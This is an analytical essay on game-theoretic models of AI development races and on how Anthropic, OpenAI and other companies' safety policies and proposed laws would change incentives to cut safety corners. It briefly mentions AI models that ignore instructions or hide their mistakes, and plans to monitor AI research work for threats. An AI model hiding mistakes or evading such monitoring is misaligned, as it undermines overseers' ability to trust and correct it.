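In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a probability. Two states compete, and the leader's odds of winning are exp(m × lead), where the lead is the difference between their scores. They call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

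More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the chance of winning. Decisiveness, m, also determines whether public information is riskier than private. With an enmity of 0.9 and a capability range of 1.44, it is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. With public information, the danger comes from close races, where luck matters most once m falls. Neither side can then gain much by cutting safety, so both quickly become more careful. With private information, the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and their incentives change more slowly.

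Ignorance is still never worse than private information in this version. But Emery-Xu and colleagues treat ignorance as a lower limit on what states know, since in practice a state has some idea of what it can build. The practical comparison is between private and public information, and the correction matters for that comparison. A developer deciding whether to let outsiders see how advanced its models are should first ask whether a month's lead would determine who wins the race.

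Decisiveness, m, affects a developer's own choice through the speed gain, g. In the running example, being the only developer to cut corners raises the chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent, and g is 2. If m were half as large, the chance would rise only to about 63 per cent, and g would fall to 1.07. If m were twice as large, the chance would rise to 90 per cent and g to 3.2. At a disaster cost of 3, that increase in g would turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

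Nobody knows m for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how certain people are about the path ahead. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would finish a bomb, and it spent far more on speed relative to safety. This fits the theory, but the country had also entered a world war, which could explain much of the change by itself.

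The three researchers also warned, in 2023, that hype about fast and certain progress could make a race more dangerous. AI has since advanced much faster than the expert surveys they cited implied. But decisiveness can still be low when progress is fast, if the lead keeps passing from one developer to another.

### Risk from the loser's model

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Overall safety becomes γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. The race gets more dangerous as the loser's weight, 1 − γ, grows.

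This differs from the result for added risk, d, where the danger from a second careless developer gave the first a reason to hold back. The results differ because γ divides a fixed total, so giving more weight to the loser's safety leaves less for the winner's, whereas d adds a new danger on top of c and leaves c unchanged.

The safety a state chooses also depends on how much it would still have to protect if it lost. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a disaster destroys the benefits of the technology, and a state that has lost to a bitter enemy places little value on those benefits. With an enmity of 0.9, they are worth a tenth as much to it as if it had won. If γ is 0.5, a state's safety work does as much to prevent a disaster when it loses as when it wins. When neither state knows its capability, the lower value of the benefits to a loser then reduces the safety both choose by 45 per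 cent, unless they were at or near the maximum. In a fully decisive race with a range of 1.44, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44, so the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

In Abraham and colleagues' table, by contrast, everyone loses c whoever wins. That assumption is reasonable for a disaster that kills people or closes down the industry, but less so for a start-up that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second. Such a rival may take risks that c alone wouldn't predict.

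### A laggard close enough to gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, the race is most dangerous when the top two teams are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a different answer by letting states choose between using a new technology at once and waiting until they have learned how to reduce its risks.

If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of gaining an advantage. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can then compete without relying on technology it barely understands.

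A version of this appears in the running example, where the developer's odds of winning rise from even to 3 to 1 if only the developer cuts corners. If a shortcut always triples the odds, a developer level with its rival goes from a 50 to a 75 per cent chance of winning, and a laggard with a 25 per cent chance goes to 50 per cent, so both gain 25 percentage points. A laggard with a 2 per cent chance reaches only about 6 per cent. The speed gain is 2 for the level developer and the near laggard, and 0.3 for the distant one. A developer should therefore expect the most restraint from the rivals furthest behind, and shouldn't assume that a rival a few months behind has given up.

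Stafford and colleagues also find that making a dangerous technology safer can make states more willing to use it, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. They call this risk compensation. The belief threshold shows how it could happen to a company. Suppose q, the chance that its rival is careful, is 50 per cent and c is 6. The developer holds back, so a disaster can come only from the rival, and the expected loss is 3. Now suppose a new safety technique cuts c by 40 per cent, to 3.6. The threshold rises from 33 to 56 per cent, the developer starts cutting corners, and the expected loss rises to 3.6. If the technique had instead lowered c to 1, the developer would still have cut corners, but the expected loss would have fallen to 1.

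### Developers that copy success

In the models so far, every player has beliefs about its rivals and calculates the best response. Companies may instead copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that hold no beliefs about each other. They race in pairs and tend to imitate the strategies that earn more, with occasional mistakes and experiments.

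In the model, each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move. Each step of the race brings a small income, and finishing first brings a large prize. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and work faster, but risk a personal setback that wipes out their earnings. Outsiders may also discover their conduct at any step, in which case they lose that step's income.

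In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, and count two safe developers' earnings per step as 1 each. Two unsafe developers earn 1.5 each, if they escape a setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3, leaving the other with nothing. Two results follow:

- Both sides do better if both are safe, provided the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent. In general, the risk must exceed 1 − 1/v, where v is the speed of unsafe work.
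- Copying leads the population to safety only if the risk is above 78 per cent, or 1 − 1/(3v). Against an even mix of opponents, a safe developer's two payoffs add up to 1 and an unsafe one's to 4.5, so an unsafe developer has to lose its earnings more than 78 per cent of the time before it does worse.

Between 33 and 78 per cent, the population drifts into carelessness although everyone would be better off with safety. Below 33 per cent, carelessness benefits the group as well as the individual developer. Adding developers that copy their opponent's last move doesn't change these limits.

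In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the prize. Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 and an income of 4 a step. With a 60 per cent risk of a setback, unsafe developers take over when the race has few steps and lose out when it has very many. Reciprocity now helps if outsiders rarely discover unsafe work, because developers that copy the opponent's last move then do better against unsafe developers than those that are always safe. When discovery is likely, the always-safe developers do better. Under some conditions the population becomes so careful that its members would earn more on average by taking risks.

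In the running example, the even-mix comparison adds each choice's payoffs against a careful and a careless rival. When c is 3, the totals are 7 for holding back and 8 for cutting corners, so imitation favours carelessness. When c is 6, they are 4 and 2, so imitation favours care. The switch comes at c = 2g, as it did under equal probabilities and in the game with small private errors. Companies that never think about their rivals' beliefs could therefore behave as that long chain of reasoning predicts.

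In Han and colleagues' main model, however, the setback affects only the developer that took the risk, while c affects everyone. They report that sharing the setback among the racers doesn't change the results for short races, probably because a safe developer that has lost such a race has little left to lose. That explanation wouldn't apply to a disaster that caused harm beyond the race.

Companies also need repeated outcomes to learn what to copy. They can see which release practices worked last year and adopt them, so the model is a fair guide to habits like the length of a testing period. But they can't learn this way to avoid a catastrophe that happens only once, because until it happens, every shortcut that caused no harm by luck will look like a success.

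### Two assumptions that set the speed gain

All of these models assume that safety slows development. Rendall and colleagues state explicitly that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and they fear that whoever discards safety may build it first.

But hurrying can backfire. Abraham and colleagues suggest that faster development could cause minor accidents, which could turn the public against AI and stall the developer that hurried. A model that ignores instructions or hides its mistakes is also a poor tool for building the next one. If a careful developer facing a careless rival had a 40 per cent chance of winning instead of 25 per cent, g would fall from 2 to 0.8, and the belief threshold at a disaster cost of 3 would fall from 67 to 27 per cent. If the chance rose above 50 per cent, g would be negative and no sensible developer would cut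 corners. Abraham and colleagues think this unlikely for AGI.

Some safety work speeds a developer up, and it will do that work whatever its rivals do. The hard decision is about the rest, such as spending another month looking for rare failures in a model that already sells. The objection is therefore a good reason to check g separately for each shortcut rather than set it to zero. If an accident at one company would bring a backlash against all of them, c should include the damage from that backlash.

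The other assumption is that first place is worth much more than second. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin, who said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world." His claim concerns the value of the prize, A − B, while m measures how easily a lead turns into a win. The speed gain, g, depends on both, so it can be low even when small leads are decisive, if second place is worth nearly as much as first.

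Coming second may well be profitable, because a follower can learn from the leader's mistakes and sell a cheaper version. Abraham and colleagues list this second-mover advantage among the things that could change their game. If second place were worth 6 instead of 2, g would fall to 1, and the threshold at a disaster cost of 3 would fall to one-third. Rivals' incentives would change in the same way, so more of them would be willing to hold back, and q might rise.

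People who think first place is decisive reply that AI could be unlike other products, because the leader's model could help build its successor and widen the lead until nobody could catch up. That possibility is serious, and it makes g larger near the end of the race than it is now. It justifies using the larger value to decide on this month's release only if the release would affect who gets to that point first.

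### Companies that disagree with themselves

Companies contain people who want different things, but game theory treats each company as a single player with one set of payoffs. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the physicist Edward Teller, who feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, privately urged the American government to delay the bomb for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but he and others stayed worried until after the first explosion, and observers in Moscow or Berlin would have seen none of this doubt.

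The same q can describe a divided company without any change to the mathematics, because what matters to rivals is whether the company finishes its tests, not who argued against them. But the estimate of q should allow for the steps between a decision and its execution. Suppose a rival's leaders are 75 per cent likely to choose restraint, and three teams must each carry it out, each with a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The rival then holds back with a probability of only 64 per cent, just below the two-thirds that a disaster cost of 3 requires. Reassurance also becomes less effective, because it reaches the leaders but may never reach the teams.

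The developer has the same problem internally. It might lose time by delaying a release, only for one hurried team to skip the test that mattered. If that happens in one case out of five, holding back prevents only four-fifths of the loss it was meant to prevent, so c in the threshold has to be multiplied by 0.8. At a disaster cost of 3, this raises the threshold from 67 to 83 per cent. The better response is usually to fix the process, since no assumption about rivals will help a developer carry out its own safety plan.

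### When one developer can wait for the other

Abraham and colleagues have both players choose at the same time, but they note that real decisions often come one after another. In a stag hunt, if the developer visibly holds back first, a willing rival does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 6 rather than 5 when c is 3. Mutual fear can then no longer make both of them careless. The belief threshold for rivals that respond now applies, and it is only 40 per cent if they always answer carelessness with carelessness. A developer that chooses second is better off still, because it can see what its rival did and doesn't need to estimate q.

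This argument is weaker if rivals don't see the move until later, as with the deployment delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Until then, the careful company is holding back on a guess about what they will do, much as if both had chosen at the same time. The argument also requires the move to be hard to undo. A company that pauses training could restart the next day, so its pause counts as a first move only if restarting would take time or cause a scandal.

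Moving first can also reward carelessness. In a game of chicken, where the world can withstand one careless developer but not two, the developer that cuts corners first gives the other a reason to be careful. A developer should check that d is smaller than g before it assumes that an early, public decision will encourage restraint.

### When rivals disagree about the danger

The table also gives both players the same view of the risk, although AI developers disagree about it. A developer's own threshold uses its own c, so a rival's view affects only q, though the effect can be large.

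Suppose the true disaster cost is 3, and every company's estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A company that puts the cost below 2 cuts corners whatever it expects its rivals to do, and about 16 per cent of companies will make an estimate that low. With one rival, q is at most 84 per cent. With three, it is at most 60 per cent, which is below the two-thirds threshold even though nobody is reckless and the average estimate is right. The company that most underestimates the danger can therefore lead the others to cut corners too.

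Sharing evidence would reduce factual errors, but it wouldn't help if companies disagree because one cares less about people outside the company.

Disagreement might also be a reason for the developer to change its own c, since three competent rivals who think a danger is small may be right. But their opinions are a biased sample, because companies that thought AI too dangerous to build aren't in the race. A developer can learn from a rival's test results and arguments, but it should give little weight to the mere fact that the rival is going ahead.

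### Which changes reverse the decision

In the last check, the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, g is 2 and there is no added risk. The developer cuts corners when c is 3, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is less than 2, and holds back when c is 6. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, with reversals in bold.

| Change | c = 3 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|
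| None | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Small leads matter half as much (g = 1.07) | **Hold back** | Hold back |
| Small leads matter twice as much (g = 3.2) | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Second place is worth 6 instead of 2 (g = 1) | **Hold back** | Hold back |
| Second place is worth −10 (g = 5) | Cut corners | **Cut corners** |
| A second careless developer adds to the danger (d = 1) | **Hold back** | Hold back |
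| Only the winner's carelessness matters | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Disaster is half as likely (c = 1.5 or 3) | Cut corners | **Cut corners** |
| The developer's own restraint fails one time in five | Cut corners | Hold back |
| Three such rivals choose independently (q = 22%) | Cut corners | **Cut corners** |
| The rival responds: 60% likely to hold back if the developer does, 30% if not | **Hold back** | Hold back |

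The choice at a disaster cost of 3 is fragile. It reverses if g falls below 1.8, c rises above 3.33, d rises above 0.5 or q rises above 67 per cent. Nobody can estimate g to within 10 per cent, so a developer in this position can't use its analysis to claim that it has to cut corners. By its own accounting, it would lose only 0.2 by holding back, and any harm to outsiders that it left out of c would easily outweigh that loss.

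At a disaster cost of 6, the choice is much more robust. To reverse it, g would have to rise above 3.6, c fall below 3.33, or q fall below 33 per cent. An error in the number of rivals is the most likely to reverse the choice, because overlooking two competitors would be enough, whereas the other inputs would have to be wrong by more than 40 per cent.

Changing one input at a time can still miss a combination of changes that reverses the choice. Suppose that c is 6, and the developer tests a value of −2 instead of 2 for second place and 45 per cent instead of 60 for q. Changing only the value of second place raises g to 3, but the developer still holds back, because 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, which is more than 3. Changing only q also leaves the developer holding back, because 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, which is more than the original g of 2. Changing both reverses the choice, because 2.7 is less than 3. These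 two errors could easily occur together, because a company that has just lost ground is likely to fear second place more and trust its rivals less.

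## Writing the assumption into company policy

Few people at a company have time to estimate q, the probability that no relevant rival cuts corners, whenever a test might delay a release. A written policy can set a default assumption in advance, which staff apply when the evidence about rivals is inconclusive, and list the evidence that would overturn that assumption. Because the evidence is inconclusive most of the time, the company will usually act on the default.

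### Anthropic's three promises about competitors

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a policy page last updated on 2 December. Appendix A covers three situations involving rivals.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
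| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
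| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

These situations fit the earlier analysis fairly well, since it also supports holding back when a developer has a secure lead, q is high, or a safeguard hardly slows the developer down.

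Anthropic does not promise to delay in the hardest case, a close race in which nobody can tell how careful the rivals are. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies, and will then have to use its judgement.

The standard of evidence is also high. Anthropic puts no number on "strong evidence", but if it means 90 per cent confidence, the company would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each of four independent rivals. In the running example, a developer facing a disaster cost of 6 should hold back once q passes one-third. A developer 70 per cent sure of all its rivals would be far above that threshold, but a rule like Appendix A wouldn't oblige it to wait.

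However, the policy also lists safeguards, outside the appendix, that Anthropic expects to maintain whatever other companies do. For AI that can automate AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including threats from its own staff. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter, and would probably require the fourth of RAND's five levels of security and controls that even a chief executive couldn't bypass. Anthropic won't commit to following those recommendations on its own. Its default is therefore well above doing no safety work, and evidence about rivals affects only how far it goes beyond that default towards the industry-wide recommendations.

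Anthropic may also pause in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, and it promises to "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) spelled out this freedom in April, after readers found the February text unclear. The six-week delay in November seems to be an example, since the reasons concerned Anthropic's own classifiers and monitoring, not its rivals. But a rival that will hold back only if Anthropic does can rely less on this freedom than it could on a promise to pause.

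The policy makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. This is sensible because the people under most pressure to release a model are also the most likely to believe the worst about rivals.

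### When the promises take effect

The first two promises depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change.

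On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model in the sense of Appendix A. Anthropic said it was still working out the implications.

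Outsiders have trouble checking such a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, when a factor of 2 would be enough to cross it. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

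Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from the public, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a reasonable explanation, but without the forecasts, competitors can't tell when Anthropic's promises start to apply. A company that wants its promise to reassure rivals should tie it to something they can see, such as a model's release or its score on a named test. That would be cruder than Anthropic's definition, which the company has revised twice since February because it is hard to apply.

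### How the default changed

The February 2026 rewrite, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, also reversed the policy's starting point. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the old policy started with strong safeguards and lowered them if rivals lagged. The new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

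The old and new policies differ in what a company does when it is unsure about its rivals. The old policy called for full safeguards until somebody showed that a rival was careless, whereas the new one requires evidence that rivals are careful or far behind before it calls for full safeguards. A company that knew exactly what its rivals were doing might behave the same way under either policy.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company stopped to improve its safety while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. In the running example, that loss would be part of the speed gain, g, because a company that values its influence on safety has more to lose by coming second. The argument has some force, but any company that considers itself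 more responsible than its rivals could make it, and most companies probably see themselves that way.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A footnote about competitors in the old policy already allowed the company to respond if that situation arose, so critics can fairly ask why it changed its default before it had the evidence. One answer is that Anthropic expected to need the exception, so a firm promise would have misled people. Strict thresholds can also distort a company's judgement by giving it a reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed them. In February, shortly before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

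These are good reasons to rewrite a policy that had become hard to apply, but weaker reasons to adopt the new default, because Anthropic could have kept the old one and stated the exception more prominently.

Other critics doubt that a company's own policy can restrain it at all. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's November share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. New shareholders may press the company harder to stay ahead. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company revised the February version four times in less than five months. Most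 of those changes were small or tightened the policy, but a competitor planning a year ahead can't assume the text will stay the same.

Amodei replies that Anthropic improves the whole industry by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thinks the method works best for a company in the lead, though being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence, and that its own standards are still far too low.

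If Amodei is right about recruitment, careless companies lose staff, which offsets some of the speed they gain by being careless. But recruits can favour a company only for the practices they know about. A company might publish a safety framework to attract them and still shorten its tests in private.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI kept the stricter starting point in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements, but only on four conditions. It would have to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

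The third condition requires the added risk, d, to be close to zero. If a second careless developer would make a disaster noticeably more likely, OpenAI couldn't use the exception. The fourth limits how far standards can fall. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its standards towards the worst developer's, but not below them.

A competitor's release is also a better trigger than a rumour about its internal testing, because outsiders can examine the released model. But the clause doesn't cover a rival that uses a dangerous model only internally. OpenAI would also still make the final decision about relaxing its own rules, just when a competitor had overtaken it.

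The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was vaguer. The company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but didn't say what evidence would count or how far it would lower its standards. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, defined risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might no longer count as dangerous, and Meta could weaken its safeguards without having to announce an exception.

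A developer should check a rival's current policy before relying on any of these clauses, because all three companies have weakened or withdrawn safety pledges.

### Two careful companies under two defaults

The choice of default matters even if both companies mean well. Suppose two companies each want to be careful as long as the other is. Under a "prove care" rule, each holds back only if it confirms that the other is careful, so if confirmation succeeds 40 per cent of the time, each holds back 40 per cent of the time. Under a "prove carelessness" rule, each holds back unless it finds evidence that the other is cutting corners. If 10 per cent of checks produce a false alarm, each holds back 90 per cent of the time.

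If the two companies' checks are independent, they both hold back 16 per cent of the time under the "prove care" rule and 81 per cent under the other. With the payoffs of the running example and the same intentions in every case, each company's expected payoff is 3.48 under the first rule and 5.43 under the second when the disaster cost is 3, and 0.96 and 4.86 when it is 6.

The gap widens if each company can check only what the other did last time. Suppose both start out careful and review their choice every quarter. Under the "prove care" rule, the share of companies holding back falls to 40 per cent, then 16, then 6, because a company that can't confirm the other's care becomes careless itself, which the other can then detect. Under the "prove carelessness" rule, if a check has a 60 per cent chance of catching a company that is cutting corners, the share falls to 90 per cent, then 85,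 and levels off at 80.

The developer loses more under the "prove carelessness" rule when its rival always cuts corners. It has the same 60 per cent chance of catching the rival, but in the other 40 per cent of cases it holds back needlessly and loses the speed gain of 2, which averages 0.8 across all cases. Under the "prove care" rule it would lose nothing, provided it never mistook a careless rival for a careful one.

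The better rule therefore depends on how likely the rival is to be careful. Against a careful rival, the developer holds back in an extra 50 per cent of cases under the "prove carelessness" rule, and gains c − g in each. The table shows how high q must be for that gain to outweigh the losses against a careless rival, if the rival doesn't react to the developer's choice.

| Chance of catching a careless rival | Average loss to a careless rival | q needed when c = 3 | q needed when c = 6 |
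|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 74% | 41% |
| 60% | 0.8 | 62% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 29% | 9% |

A developer that can rarely detect carelessness needs a lot of trust before it adopts the "prove carelessness" rule, at least if the disaster cost is low. It can reduce the possible loss by applying the rule to one release at a time and reviewing the evidence before the next, since a single late release rarely decides the race. Any added risk also reduces the loss.

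Anthropic's second promise resembles the "prove care" rule, and OpenAI's clause resembles the other rule. The example exaggerates the difference between the two companies, because Anthropic keeps many safeguards even when it can't confirm anything about its rivals. But it does point to a real risk for the more expensive measures on Anthropic's industry-wide list. Several companies with policies like Appendix A could all be willing to adopt those measures and still fail to do so, because none of them could prove that the others were willing.

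### How outside testing and law would change the numbers

A company can't do much on its own about its rivals' secrecy, but outside testing could. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes many of the details. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check that its safeguards worked as described.

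These measures would make carelessness easier to catch, including careless internal use that competitors can't see. In the table, at a disaster cost of 3, raising the chance of catching a careless rival from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the trust needed from 62 to 29 per cent. Companies that expect evaluators to catch them may also take more care, which would raise q itself. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. If it were the only company to do so, its rivals would learn something about it without giving it any information in return.

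Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. If regulators would stop a poorly tested model, skipping the tests wouldn't help a company win, so g would fall for everyone. Lifland supports this power but expects arguments over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them.

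Liability would also lower g. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. A company that cuts corners faces this liability whatever its rivals do, so the expected cost is subtracted from its speed gain. If that cost were 0.5 in the running example, g would fall from 2 to 1.5, and the belief threshold at a disaster cost of 3 would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it is enough. Liability works best for accidents that a company could afford to pay for, and after a true catastrophe nobody would be able to collect damages.

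Changing c, the loss from a disaster, is harder. A law that halted every developer's training after a serious accident would raise c, because each company would lose more from its own carelessness and from its rivals'. The public incident reports that Amodei proposes wouldn't change the actual danger, but they would give companies a shared estimate of it, which can make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

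### What a waiting period would do

For the speed limit, Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. The wait would make it harder for the leading developer to widen its lead with its best model, so a small lead would be less decisive and g would fall.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days and may lengthen the delay over time. Suppose waiting alone lowers a company's chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent. In the running example, that is an expected loss of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, on top of the lost time. If its rival waits too, its chance returns to 50 per cent and it loses only the time. Companies can therefore favour a shared waiting period and still be reluctant to go first.

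Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these measures would cause. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

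By the same model's estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay, which held up a training run but not the rest of its research, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The estimate and Amodei's description can both be right, because a company loses sales and prestige when a model is late, even if its researchers carry on much as before.

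### The limits of a domestic law

An American law would leave foreign developers free to race. Suppose a company has three domestic rivals that are each 80 per cent likely to hold back, and one foreign rival that is 50 per cent likely to. If their choices are independent, q, the probability that all four hold back, is about 26 per cent. A law that made each domestic rival 98 per cent likely to hold back would raise q to 47 per cent. That is enough for restraint when the disaster cost is 6, but not when it is 3. No domestic law could raise q above 50 per cent unless it also affected the foreign rival.

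In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatures, AI company employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would matter most between governments that trust each other least, because each could verify the other's restraint instead of relying on promises.

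Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much international agreement is necessary. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep controls on chip exports, but he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate, then resume slowly if China seemed determined to race. They differ mainly over how long the safety work will take. If a few extra months were enough, the United States could use part of its lead and would need less trust in China. If the work takes many years, whether restraint can succeed depends largely on what China does.

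### The charge of regulatory capture

Some opponents think leading AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts this accusation.

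The charge has some basis. Testing and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its income than they cost a start-up, and a rule that slows everybody equally helps the leader stay ahead. Anthropic has also backed weaker legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than no bill. In November Amodei argued instead that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

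A company can profit from a rule that also makes the race safer, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is good. It is more useful to ask whom each rule would slow down. A waiting period for models with "significantly greater capabilities" would mostly slow the leading companies, and the others could use the time to catch up. An expensive licence that every developer needed would mostly hold back the companies that are already behind. Legislators could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers whose models are far from the frontier, which Anthropic also recommends in its policy.

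None of the November proposals is law yet. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and may pass a bill, but the White House could resist it. A company writing its policy now should therefore estimate q from the laws already in force. It can also name in advance the events that would change its default, such as the start of mandatory testing for all its close rivals, so that it doesn't have to argue about the change in the middle of a race.
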